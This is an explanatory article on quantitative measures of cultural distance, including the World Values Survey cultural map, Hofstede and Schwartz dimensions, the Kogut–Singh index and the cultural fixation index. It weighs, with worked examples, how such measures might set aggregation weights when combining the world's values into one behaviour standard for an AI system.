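# Quantitative measures of cultural distance and their use in weighting value systems

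## What cultural distance and aggregation weights are

Cultural distance is a number measuring how much two populations differ in their values, beliefs or practices. Psychologists, economists and management scholars compute it in several ways, mostly from surveys in which people in many countries answer the same questions. An aggregation weight sets how much one person's or one group's values count when somebody combines the values of many into a single result. The two numbers need not be related, but anyone who wants an AI system to follow values drawn from the whole world has to choose weights, and one suggestion is to base them partly on cultural distance.

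Suppose a company runs one AI model for users in nearly every country and wants a single written standard for how the model should behave. The standard has to cover, for example, how the model advises a young woman whose parents forbid her to marry the man she has chosen. People in Sweden and Pakistan may well want different answers, and the company wants to draw on both. OpenAI has already done something like this on a small scale. In August 2025, its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. It found that people largely agreed with the Model Spec, and it made some changes where they did not.

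Any such exercise uses weights, even if no one states them. If every participant counts once, a country's weight is its share of the participants, so whoever recruited them set the weights.

### Value systems and the consensus made from them

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) describes a value system as having four elements: the values relevant to a context, the alternatives available in it, a person or group's view of how far each alternative promotes or demotes each value (their interpretation of the values), and their preferences among the values (their priorities). People can share a value but interpret it differently. The paper's example is a funeral, where mourners in Western cultures show respect by wearing black and mourners in Asian cultures by wearing white. Priorities can also change with context, since someone who normally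 puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) formalizes this by defining the value system of an agent *j* as a ranking, with ties allowed, of the things *j* might choose. The ranking is computed by scoring each option for its alignment with each value, then combining the scores using positive weights that sum to one. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. These weights represent how much a single agent cares about each value relative to the others, such as security relative to freedom, whereas aggregation weights are applied across agents. The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses the letter *w* for both.

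A consensus value system is the single value system that an aggregation rule produces from many. The original systems can belong to citizens, stakeholders or, as Lera-Leri and colleagues expressly allow, countries. Despite the name, nobody has to agree with the result. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) takes up an earlier warning that people may be "naturally clustered around different consensuses", in which case a single consensus would represent no individual. Its method builds several agreed value systems and groups people around each. A company that insists on one standard for everybody cannot use this method, whatever weights it chooses.

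### Where a weight enters

In an average, the weight multiplies each group's score before the scores go into the sum, and the total of the weights divides the result. In a vote, it is the number of votes a group casts. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a formula that covers a whole family of rules. Write *R<sub>i</sub>*[*j*] for the rank that member *i* gives to value *j*, *R<sub>S</sub>*[*j*] for the rank in the consensus, and *w<sub>i</sub>* for the member's weight. The consensus is the ranking that makes this quantity as small as possible:

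$$U_p = \left[\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i\,\bigl|R_i[j]-R_S[j]\bigr|^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

The parameter *p* sets how heavily large disagreements count. At *p* = 1 all disagreement counts in proportion to its size, and the consensus settles among the majority; the paper calls this the utilitarian solution. As *p* grows the consensus moves towards the outliers. In the limit, *p* = ∞, the rule looks only at the member who disagrees most and makes that disagreement as small as it can, which the paper calls egalitarian. At that point the weights drop out altogether. (The exponent 1/*p* pulls any positive weight, however small, towards one.)

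The weights are harder to see when a model is trained on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Fitting the reward model minimises a sum of prediction errors, with one term for each comparison, and a developer can multiply each term by a weight for the rater's group. If the developer sets no weights, groups are still weighted by how many comparisons they supply, so a group that supplies ten times as many has about ten times the influence.

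Rating scales introduce their own weights. In a follow-up to its survey, OpenAI used criteria for good answers that participants had rated. The sign of a rating showed whether the model should do what the criterion described or avoid it, and the magnitude, from 0 to 10, showed how much the participant cared. Adding up such ratings gives more influence to people who habitually answer 10 than to people who habitually answer 4. Participants could also write in their own criteria, which nobody else saw, so each of these reflects only one person's opinion.

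### Two baselines and a proposal

Population weights count each country in proportion to its number of people. Every person therefore counts the same, at least if the national figure fairly represents the country's people, but much of the weight goes to a few large countries. In a standard that covered the whole world, India and China would together hold more than a third of the total. Equal country weights count every country the same regardless of size, as the United Nations General Assembly does. This protects small states, but it makes the result depend on where borders run. A cultural region of twenty states gets twenty times the weight of an equally populous region that forms one state.

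Neither baseline accounts for how similar countries are to each other. The proposal is to adjust the weights using measured distance, so that many similar cultures do not outweigh a distinct one. Distance weights rise with a group's average cultural distance from the other groups. A redundancy discount lowers a group's weight when others in the set closely resemble it.

An invented example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Countries A, B and C have 20 million people each, and their average ratings of how justifiable divorce is, on a scale from 1 to 10, are 7, 7.5 and 8. Country D has 300 million people and an average of 2. The example assumes that A, B and C would vote for a permissive rule and D against it. "D counts double" refers to a mild distance weighting that starts from equal country weights and doubles D's.

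| Rule | Equal country weights | Population weights | D counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 (weighted median) | anywhere from 7 to 7.5 | 2 | 7 |
| *p* = 2 (weighted average) | 6.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| *p* = ∞ (smallest worst disagreement) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Vote on the permissive rule | passes, 3 to 1 | fails, 60 million to 300 million | passes, 3 to 2 |

Switching baselines changes the result far more here than doubling D's weight does. The extra weight moves the average noticeably, hardly changes the median and doesn't change the vote. The egalitarian rule moves the result much closer to D without measuring cultural distance. So distance weighting is only part of a design, and there are other ways to protect an outlier. D is large here, but the proposal is meant for small outliers, which would have almost no influence under population weights.

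### The World Values Survey

Most of the data for these calculations come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* page, the survey has completed seven waves and has been run in over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population. This coverage matters because psychology has drawn most of its data from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. We could learn little about the distance between Nigeria and Bangladesh from a measure based only on those societies.

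The World Values Survey's target population is everyone aged 18 or over who has lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship or language. According to its data record, most interviews have been face to face, though some countries have used post, telephone or the web. National teams translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks, which leaves out smaller language groups.

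For the 2017–2022 wave, the required effective sample was 1,200 people in countries of more than 2 million and 1,000 in smaller ones. In a country of 2.4 million, each respondent stands for about 2,000 residents, and in a country of 1.2 billion, for about a million. A researcher who pools the raw answers therefore gives countries nearly equal weight, perhaps without noticing. South Africa is one exception. *TRACKING THE PULSE OF THE PEOPLE* reports that its sample in the current wave is roughly triple the usual size, to cover the country's diversity, so pooling the raw answers would give South Africa about three times the usual weight.

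The Greek version of the World Values Survey's current questionnaire, *WVS 2025 Questionnaire* (2025), has 250 items in thirteen blocks. They cover topics such as family, trust, security, immigration, religion, politics and whether artificial intelligence is good or bad for humanity. A block of 16 items on ethical values and norms asks respondents to rate acts such as theft, bribery, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, the death penalty and a man beating his wife on a scale from never to always justifiable. Interviewers must ask every question in the same order and may not rephrase any of them.

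Wave 8 is still under way. According to a World Values Survey (2025) call for researchers, it began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand and aims to cover over 80 countries. National teams raise their own money. In *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, the Policy Institute at King's announced a £1 million grant for the British survey of 2026. At the time of the call, teams in Chile, Germany, Mexico and several other places were still looking for funding. The call also sought people to lead surveys in Central America, Sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. If nobody funds a country's survey, that country has no data, and its weight is zero in a standard based on the data alone.

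The *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) makes the European Values Study responsible for Europe, with its own questionnaire and a core of shared items. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline dates the start of fieldwork in the first country to December 2025. As of October 2026, many countries were still due to begin in 2026 and 2027, so the European part will run past the planned end of wave 8. The most recent complete worldwide data are in the joint file for 2017–2022, which covers over 156,000 respondents from 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice.

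### What a mathematical distance requires

Calling a number a distance suggests that it behaves like miles on a map. Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for measures that do. For any points *x*, *y* and *z*, a metric *d* never goes below zero and meets these conditions:

- *d*(*x*, *x*) = 0, and the distance between two different points is above zero.
- *d*(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*y*, *x*), which is symmetry.
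- *d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*), the triangle inequality: a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct way.

Cultural measures can fail each of these conditions. A comparison of national averages gives a distance of zero for two countries with the same average, even if one is unanimous and the other is evenly divided. A measure of how foreign people find each other can be asymmetric, since Canadians may feel closer to Americans than Americans do to Canadians. Squared differences break the triangle inequality, and the Kogut–Singh index, a widely used measure of cultural distance, averages them. If three countries score 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, the squared difference between the first and third is 4, which is more than the sum of the other two squared differences, 1 and 1.

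Even if a distance measure passes all the tests, that does not give meaning to the ratios of its distances, which a weighting rule relies on when it gives a group more weight for being "twice as far" from the others. The square root of any metric is also a metric, and it turns a distance four times as large into one only twice as large. Something else has to give the ratios meaning, such as an argument about what one unit of difference amounts to.

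### What the evidence has to answer

Two countries can appear far apart on a measure of cultural distance because their people hold different values, or because they understood a translated question differently or trusted the interviewer less. One interviewer for Universitas Sebelas Maret's *World Values Survey Indonesia Wave 8* had the impression that some respondents gave "safe answers", as if hesitant to say what they thought. If such caution is more common in some countries than in others, part of the measured distance reflects how openly people answered rather than what they value.

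A cultural distance totalled over all 250 items in the Greek questionnaire mixes moral disagreement with much else. Only 16 of the items belong to the block on ethical values and norms. Others plainly touch on morality, such as those on the rights of women, but many concern confidence in television or worry about burglary. Similarly, in the funeral example, a record of what mourners wear would show a gap between two cultures that both mean to show respect.

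No survey can settle whether cultural difference should affect how much anyone counts. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) calls aggregation "another value-laden process" and says that different methods will plausibly benefit different stakeholders. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) calls for transparent aggregation, so that people can see what weight their values get. Transparency would help people object, but a published formula can still be unfair. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe *w<sub>i</sub>* as "social influence", which could mean either the influence a member has or the influence it ought to have. The same large distance from other countries could arise because a country has kept a moral insight they lost, because its people are afraid to answer honestly, or because it still tolerates wife-beating.

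## Surveys summarised as national averages

The simplest way to compare two countries is to average each country's survey answers and take the difference between the averages. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, Hofstede's dimensions and Schwartz's cultural values all reduce each country to a few numbers this way. The Kogut–Singh index combines two countries' numbers into a single distance.

### From answers to coordinates

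The cultural map plots countries on two axes. Ronald Inglehart published an early version in 1997, and he and the political scientist Christian Welzel later revised it. It uses only ten indicators from the World Values Survey, which has several hundred variables. International Futures' *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey variables in a forecasting model, explains that five indicators per axis are enough to reproduce each dimension. The table gives the answers that move a country towards the traditional or survival end, and how strongly each correlates with its axis across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

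| Answer | Axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | traditional | 0.91 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | traditional | 0.88 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | traditional | 0.78 |
| I am very proud of my nationality | traditional | 0.78 |
| More respect for authority would be good | traditional | 0.72 |
| Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say | survival | 0.86 |
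| I am not very happy | survival | 0.81 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | survival | 0.78 |
| I have not signed a petition and never would | survival | 0.77 |
| You have to be careful about trusting people | survival | 0.56 |

Eight of these are single questions. The item on children is an index based on which qualities respondents pick, up to five, from a list. For the item on order and prices, respondents choose their top two of four national goals. Choosing order and stable prices scores 1, choosing free speech and more say in government scores 3, and any other pair scores 2.

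De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, rebuilt the map from the 2010–2014 wave. Their replication and the International Futures guide together give the recipe:

1. Average each country's answers to each indicator. With 54 countries, this gives a table of 54 rows and 10 columns.
2. Run a factor analysis on the table. This looks for a few underlying scores that reproduce most of the differences between the rows. Countries where God matters a lot also tend to reject abortion, so one number can predict both averages fairly well.
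3. Keep the two strongest factors and rotate them, so that each indicator correlates strongly with one axis and weakly with the other. (The usual method is called varimax.)
4. Compute each country's score on both axes. These are its coordinates.

Researchers name the dimensions after seeing which indicators go together. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, describe traditional societies as religious, patriotic and deferential to authority, with strong ties between parents and children. Secular-rational societies are the opposite. Survival values prioritise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust and little tolerance of outsiders, while self-expression values prioritise quality of life and individual freedom.

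Researchers choose how to rotate the axes. In the replication by De Benedictis and colleagues, the strongest component runs from belief in God and distrust at one end to tolerance of homosexuality and abortion at the other, so it mixes items that the published map separates. Rotating both axes together doesn't change the distances between countries, provided the scores on each axis have the same spread. Factor scores normally do, with a standard deviation of one on every axis. A one-point gap therefore counts the same on both axes, even if one accounts for much more of the difference between countries.

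Researchers also differ in how they calculate the coordinates. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which places language models on the map alongside countries, standardises each person's answers before averaging them. It drops an indicator for a country if too many people there left it unanswered. This keeps each country's coordinates comparable over time, but two countries' coordinates can then be based on different questions.

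### Measuring a distance on the map

Inglehart and Welzel published coordinates for 64 societies surveyed in 1999–2001. Sweden, whose people might well disagree with Pakistanis about the young woman whose parents forbid her marriage, scores 1.60 on the traditional to secular-rational axis and 2.22 on the survival to self-expression axis. Pakistan scores −1.40 and −1.18. Pythagoras gives the distance:

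$$d = \sqrt{(1.60+1.40)^2 + (2.22+1.18)^2} = \sqrt{9.00+11.56} \approx 4.5$$

The United States, at −0.53 and 1.64, is 2.2 from Sweden and 0.4 from Canada. Sweden is closer to Japan (1.6) than to the United States, because Americans are much more religious and patriotic than people in most other rich countries.

Some of the 4.5 is certainly moral difference. In the later wave that De Benedictis and colleagues used, Swedes on average rated the justifiability of abortion at 8.0 out of 10 and Pakistanis at 1.5. But abortion and homosexuality are the only two indicators on which people judge an act. Happiness is not a value, trust is largely a belief about how other people behave, and signing petitions depends partly on what a government allows. If Pakistanis became happier, Pakistan would move towards Sweden on the map even if nobody's moral views changed.

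The distance between countries is also related to their wealth. Inglehart and Welzel found that income per head alone explained 60 percent of the differences between countries on the survival to self-expression axis, but only 14 percent on the other axis. Adding the make-up of the workforce, years under communist rule and a country's cultural zone raised these figures to 84 and 80 percent. Weights based on this map would therefore partly follow income, although people can hold a value sincerely whatever led them to it.

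### What the 70 percent covers

Inglehart and Welzel write, in a description of the map reproduced by the Swedish university KTH, that the two axes account for "more than 70 percent of the cross-national variance" in the ten indicators. De Benedictis and colleagues got 71 percent. These figures are the share of the variation in countries' average answers to those ten questions that can be recovered from the two coordinates. They don't cover differences between people in the same country or the rest of the questionnaire.

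The remaining 29 percent can matter a great deal for a particular pair of countries. In the 1999–2001 scores, Poland is at −0.44 and −0.56 and India at −0.53 and −0.50, so they are only 0.11 apart, closer than the United States and Canada. Few people who know Poland and India would believe they are that similar. They probably differ in ways that are lost when the answers are reduced to two axes, or that the ten questions don't cover, such as caste or what adult children owe their parents.

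The 70 percent figure is partly due to the choice of indicators, since the ten were chosen because they represent the two dimensions well. Inglehart's 1997 analysis of more than twenty variables found that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variance, but Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed 40 items and found that two components explained 80.7 percent. National averages do seem to fall into a few broad patterns that the ten indicators didn't create. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that human belief systems "boil down to" the two dimensions, but the evidence is about national averages, so it can't support a claim about the beliefs of individual people.

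Some averages are also based on incomplete responses. In the data that De Benedictis and colleagues used, about 35 percent of respondents in Yemen have no recorded answer on homosexuality, and about 30 percent in Algeria have none on petitions. If the people who skip a question differ from those who answer it, the country's position is off by an unknown amount.

### Hofstede's dimensions and Schwartz's values

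The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede started from a company's staff surveys. Between 1967 and 1973, IBM questioned its employees around the world about their work. Think Insights' *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions* puts the number at over 100,000 people in 50 countries. From the national averages Hofstede derived four dimensions:

- Power distance: how far people accept that power is unequal.
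- Individualism: whether people put their own goals ahead of loyalty to a group.
- Masculinity: whether achievement and competition matter more than care and quality of life.
- Uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity.

According to Mind Tools' *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions*, Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence with Michael Bond and Michael Minkov, and they scored countries from 0 to 100 on each dimension.

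IBM's staff in Turkey and Brazil did similar jobs for the same employer, so differences between them are less likely to come from differences in occupation. But they were not typical Turks or Brazilians, and a survey about bosses and careers is a poor source of views on euthanasia or on what people owe strangers. A high power distance score is at best indirect evidence about morality.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked about values more directly. His survey lists values such as equality, obedience or wealth, and people rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz uses one set of values to describe individuals and another to describe cultures, because items that go together across people need not go together across countries. At the level of cultures he has seven, which form three contrasts:

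- Embeddedness, where people find meaning through their group and its traditions, against autonomy, which he divides into intellectual autonomy (following one's own ideas) and affective autonomy (seeking one's own enjoyment).
- Hierarchy against egalitarianism, which is about whether unequal roles or equal moral standing hold a society together.
- Mastery against harmony, which is about changing the world or fitting into it.

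Lera-Leri and colleagues describe a value system in terms of priorities and interpretation. Schwartz's ratings capture priorities fairly well but miss interpretation. Two peoples can both give "honouring parents" a 6 when one takes it to mean regular phone calls and the other takes it to mean letting parents choose one's husband.

### The Kogut–Singh index

Bruce Kogut and Harbir Singh published their index in 1988 to study how companies enter foreign markets. They wanted to know whether cultural distance makes a firm more likely to set up a joint venture or a new subsidiary than to buy a local company, and they found that it does. For this they needed one number per pair of countries. With *d* dimensions, *I<sub>ij</sub>* for country *j*'s score on dimension *i*, and *V<sub>i</sub>* for the variance of that dimension across countries, the distance between countries *c* and *j* is

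$$CD_{cj} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(I_{ij}-I_{ic})^2}{V_i}$$

Dividing by the variance keeps a dimension with widely scattered scores from dominating. The calculation below is for Brazil and Turkey on Hofstede's four original dimensions, with a round variance of 500 for each dimension to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Dimension | Brazil | Turkey | Squared difference | Divided by 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
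| Power distance | 69 | 66 | 9 | 0.018 |
| Individualism | 38 | 37 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Masculinity | 49 | 45 | 16 | 0.032 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 76 | 85 | 81 | 0.162 |

The last column adds up to 0.214, and dividing by four gives a distance of about 0.05. Slovakia and Sweden are 9.04 apart on the same index, mostly because Slovakia scores extremely high on masculinity and Sweden extremely low.

The formula can be applied to value frameworks other than Hofstede's. *Are Hofstede's and Schwartz's value frameworks congruent?* applied it to Schwartz's values as well, for 23 countries. The formula has become the standard measure of cultural distance in management research, and the original article had over 6,000 citations by 2019.

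The index has also drawn a lot of criticism. One problem is that it averages squared differences without taking the square root, which exaggerates large distances. Slovakia and Sweden come out about 170 times as far apart as Brazil and Turkey, but only 13 times as far apart after taking square roots. The squaring also breaks the triangle inequality. South Africa is 2.37 from Slovakia and 2.67 from Sweden, a total of 5.04, yet Slovakia and Sweden are 9.04 apart. Taking the square root fixes this too. Anyone who wants weights in proportion to distance has to decide first whether to take the square root, because the same data could give weights that differ by a factor of 170 or of 13.

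Treating all dimensions equally is another problem. *A generic conceptualization of the cultural distance index* criticises the Kogut–Singh approach for neglecting how dimensions align with each other and how much each should count. In Hofstede's data, countries with high power distance tend to be low on individualism, so adding the two squared gaps counts much of the same contrast twice. There is also no reason to think that a difference of one standard deviation in uncertainty avoidance matters as much, morally or otherwise, as the same difference in individualism.

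*Is Distance the Same Across Cultures?* uses Hofstede's data for 69 countries to argue that the meaning of distance depends on the country it is measured from. On individualism, the United States has the highest score, 91, so countries further from it are always less individualist. Japan scores 46, which is 45 points below the United States and 40 points above Guatemala, which scores 6. A list of countries by distance from Japan would therefore put the United States and Guatemala close together, even though they are near-opposites on individualism.

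Anne-Wil Harzing, a former research assistant of Hofstede's, complains in *Should we distance ourselves from the cultural distance concept?* (2016) that researchers have used his work in an "increasingly mechanistic way". A number from a simple formula is easy to add to any analysis, even if no one has asked why distance should matter there.

That ease is also the main defence of the index. The University of Tartu's *ESS/EVS-based Cultural Distance Indices*, a dataset that applies the Kogut–Singh logic to European surveys, calls a composite index simple, tangible and convenient, but warns that two pairs of countries can have equal totals for different reasons. Squaring doesn't change which of two pairs is further apart, so it does no harm when only the ranking matters. Squaring could even be right if the trouble cultural difference causes grows faster than the difference itself. The more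 careful defenders treat the index as a starting point and say researchers should first work out how cultural difference produces the effect they are studying, then choose the data and formula to suit.

A company entering a foreign market could choose between squared and plain distance by checking which better predicts costly misunderstandings. A weighting rule for value systems has no comparable outcome to check against, so this kind of test cannot settle the choice.

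### What an average leaves out

Brazil and Turkey are culturally almost identical on the Kogut–Singh index. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, use the pair to show how the index can mislead. Beliefs and values vary more within Brazil than within Turkey, and the two countries are at opposite ends of a scale of how much deviant behaviour a society tolerates. The variance in the Kogut–Singh formula doesn't capture the differences among Brazilians, because it measures only how far countries' averages differ from each other.

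A consensus value system that uses only national averages would treat an evenly divided country as moderate, though hardly anyone there holds a moderate view.

Some questions have no sensible average because their answers have no natural ranking, as when people choose their top national priorities from order, prices, free speech and more say in government. The cultural map scores these answers 1, 2 or 3, which gives the same 2 to someone who picks order and free speech and someone who picks prices and more say. Muthukrishna and colleagues prefer the cultural fixation index (CFST), which compares the whole distribution of answers.

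De Benedictis and colleagues point to another loss of information, which would remain even if a measure compared every question's full distribution separately. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people believe in God and half trust others, but the believers are the people who trust others in one country and the people who don't in the other. The countries look identical on each question, yet religion plays a very different social role in each. To capture this, the researchers estimated how answers to the ten indicators depend on one another in each of 54 countries, and split the distance between countries into two parts. The part based on the questions taken separately had a correlation of 0.89 with distance on the cultural map, while the part based on the links between questions had a correlation of −0.03. Distance on the map therefore gives practically no information about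 this second kind of difference. It is less clear whether the difference is a moral one, since a link between faith and trust could reflect doctrine, or just who lives near whom.

### How distances change over time

All the map distances worked out above come from interviews held around 2000. A newer version of the map from 2023 covers 111 countries and societies, according to Leuphana University Lüneburg's *New World Values Survey* (2023). The World Values Survey describes countries' positions relative to each other as "astoundingly stable", even as populations drift towards secular and self-expression values. (It calls the drift "emancipatory moral progression", so the map's own publishers aren't neutral about which corner is better.)

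Jackson and Medvedev tested whether the gaps between countries' values are growing. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures, collected between 1981 and 2022, to the 40 value items included in every wave. They rescaled each item to run from 0 to 1, computed each country's average, and then computed the standard deviation of those averages in each wave, which rises if countries are moving apart.

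Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 items. The spread of national averages grew by 141 percent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution, 61 percent for euthanasia and 42 percent for the importance of obedience in children. Across all items, the trend was much weaker, with the typical country moving away from the global median by about 0.003 per wave, or roughly 0.02 over the whole period, on a scale from 0 to 1. The divergence is concentrated in sexual morality, death and the upbringing of children, topics on which a worldwide standard for an AI system would be most contentious.

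The measured distance between two countries can quickly go out of date. In the survey's first round in each country, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest data, the figures are 18 and 49 percent, so the gap has reversed and grown from 7 points to 31.

Between 2000 and 2020, Hong Kong and Canada both roughly doubled their income per head, but their values moved apart on one item and closer on another. Their gap on homosexuality widened from 0.20 to 0.30. Over the same period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in children rose from 19 to 52 percent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 percent in Canada, which narrowed the gap from 34 points to 5. A single total distance hides these opposite changes.

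These results don't necessarily contradict the claim of stable positions, since countries can keep their order while the gaps between them widen. Researchers can miss this widening if they compute factor scores separately for each wave and scale them to a standard deviation of one, because the overall spread is then the same in every wave. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* avoids this by computing the means and standard deviations once, over respondents from all waves.

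The divergence could just reflect the survey reaching more varied countries over the years, so Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis with only the 33 countries that had data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries also became more distinctive after the 1990s, but with no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Divergence seems to have slowed, so the trend of the 1980s and 1990s is a poor guide to the next twenty years. They also caution that other items might show a different pattern and that the survey may miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

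Values diverged globally but converged within regions. Similarity in wealth was the strongest predictor of similar values throughout, but the standardised effect of geographical closeness rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. A redundancy discount would therefore give neighbouring countries less weight over time, even if their sizes stayed the same.

Jackson and Medvedev also measured how far each country's averages lie from the global median. They found that richer countries lie further from it, mainly because people in wealthy Western countries hold unusual views on personal freedom. On these data, distance weighting would give much of the extra weight to countries like Sweden and Norway.

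Extra weight would also go to countries whose people agree with each other. Jackson and Medvedev found that the more citizens disagree among themselves, the closer their country tends to be to the rest of the world. The effect is small and probably partly arithmetic, since opposing views cancel out and leave an average near the middle. Their examples of divided countries include India and South Africa. Both would tend to count as ordinary under weights based on the distance between averages, though each contains groups that may be as far from the global median as Sweden is.

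## Surveys compared by the full spread of answers

Opposing views within a country cancel out in a national average. Comparing the share of people who give each answer can avoid some of this problem. The cultural fixation index (CFST) uses these shares to measure how much of the variation in answers lies between two populations rather than within them.

### A measure from genetics

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the original fixation index, FST, to measure how far a species is divided into separate breeding groups. For a gene with two variants, FST is close to 0 if two populations interbreed freely, because each variant is then about as common in one as in the other. FST is 1 if everyone in the first population has one variant and everyone in the second has the other. *Why cultural distance can promote* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) compares FST to *R*², the share of variation that a statistical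 model explains, for a model whose only predictor is group membership.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath applied the index to culture, using World Values Survey answers from neighbouring countries. They wanted to know whether human groups differ enough for competition between them to spread cooperative norms. According to Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, the index is mostly far higher for culture than for genes. Muthukrishna and colleagues later computed CFST for 80 countries to help psychologists find populations different enough from Americans to test whether a finding holds more widely. In CFST, each survey question takes the place of a position in the genome, and each possible answer that of a gene variant.

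In the simplest evolutionary model, the size of FST has a definite meaning. If helping has a cost *c* to the helper and a benefit *b* to the group, helpers can become more common when FST is above *c*/*b*. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the threshold is 0.1. Beheim and Bell call this role in models of cooperation the main justification for the index, and point out that the statistics alone don't make 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 large or small. Someone who uses CFST to weight moral views has no such threshold, and would need a separate argument for how to interpret a value of 0.1.

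### One question, two countries

The usual formula is

$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

For a single question, *H<sub>T</sub>* is the chance that two people give different answers when they are drawn at random from both countries together. *H<sub>g</sub>* is the same chance for two people from the same country, averaged over the two countries. Suppose a third of people in one country and two-thirds in the other say divorce can be justified, and the two countries count equally:

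1. Within either country, two random people disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
2. In the two countries together, half the people say yes, so two random people disagree with probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.
3. The index is (1/2 − 4/9) ÷ 1/2 = 1/9, or about 0.11.

If the shares who say yes are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, with average *p̄*, the same steps give

$$F_{ST} = \frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

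This squares the gap between the two countries, as the Kogut–Singh index does, and then divides by a quantity that shrinks when nearly everyone agrees. The table shows the effect. (The last column matters later.)

| Yes in country 1 | Yes in country 2 | Gap in points | FST | Square root of FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 55% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
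| 0% | 10% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 100% | 20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the gap from 10 to 20 points around the middle of the scale multiplies the index by four. Muthukrishna and colleagues warn that 0.6 is not twice as large as 0.3. The same 10-point gap also counts about five times as much at the bottom of the scale as in the middle. If nobody in one country and a tenth of people in another think it acceptable for a man to beat his wife, those countries are further apart on the index than countries at 45 and 55 percent. This weighting may be morally reasonable, since unanimous rejection differs from rejection with exceptions, but it comes from a formula for gene variants and nobody chose it on moral grounds.

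The same division limits how high the index can go. *Mathematical constraints on FST* (Alcala and Rosenberg, 2022) shows that the limit depends on the frequency of the most common variant. If 90 percent of the combined population of two equally sized countries gives the same answer to a yes/no question, the index can reach at most 0.11, and only if everyone who gives the other answer lives in one country.

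When a question has more than two possible answers, FST can be well below 1 even if two countries have no answers in common. Suppose half the people in one country attend religious services weekly and half on holy days, while in the other country half attend once a year and half never. FST is only 0.33, because people within each country also disagree with each other.

However, the index can show differences between countries whose average answers are the same. If everyone in one country answers "neither agree nor disagree" and people in another are evenly divided between agreeing and disagreeing, the averages are identical but the index is 0.6. This result depends on treating the answers as separate categories. Muthukrishna and colleagues also give a formula for continuous data, which would give zero for these two countries because its numerator contains only the groups' averages.

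The accepted manuscript of their article prints a formula for the variation between groups that doesn't match its own examples. The formula divides by *s* − 1, where *s* is the number of groups, so with two groups it divides the sum of two squared deviations by 1 instead of 2. This doubles the result, giving 0.22 for shares of 1/3 and 2/3, and 2 for countries that disagree completely. The manuscript's examples come out at 0.11 and 1, which fit the version without the doubling. The *cultFST* function in AnthroTools, a software package for anthropologists, also avoids the doubling by weighting each group by its share of the people. The manuscript's table of countries doesn't show which version produced it. If it was the printed one, every distance is double the share of variation it is supposed to represent, though the ratios between distances are unaffected.

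Unequal sample sizes can change the ratios. If one country's sample is three times as large as the other's and the calculation weights groups by their number of respondents, shares of 1/3 and 2/3 give 0.086 instead of 0.11. Anyone who computes CFST from national samples should therefore equalise the sample sizes first.

### Which questions and which answers

Muthukrishna and colleagues included questions about values, beliefs and behaviours that they judged people could acquire from their culture. They left out demographic questions, such as age and sex, and questions that only make sense in one region, such as confidence in the North American Free Trade Agreement. CFST is the unweighted average over the remaining questions, so a topic with twenty questions counts twenty times as much as one with a single question.

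They then merged graded answers. "Very important" and "rather important" became one answer, and "not very important" and "not at all important" became another. If a scale had a midpoint, they kept it as a third answer. No question ended up with more than four answers. Religious attendance, for instance, went from seven to four: weekly or more, monthly or on holy days, yearly or less, and never.
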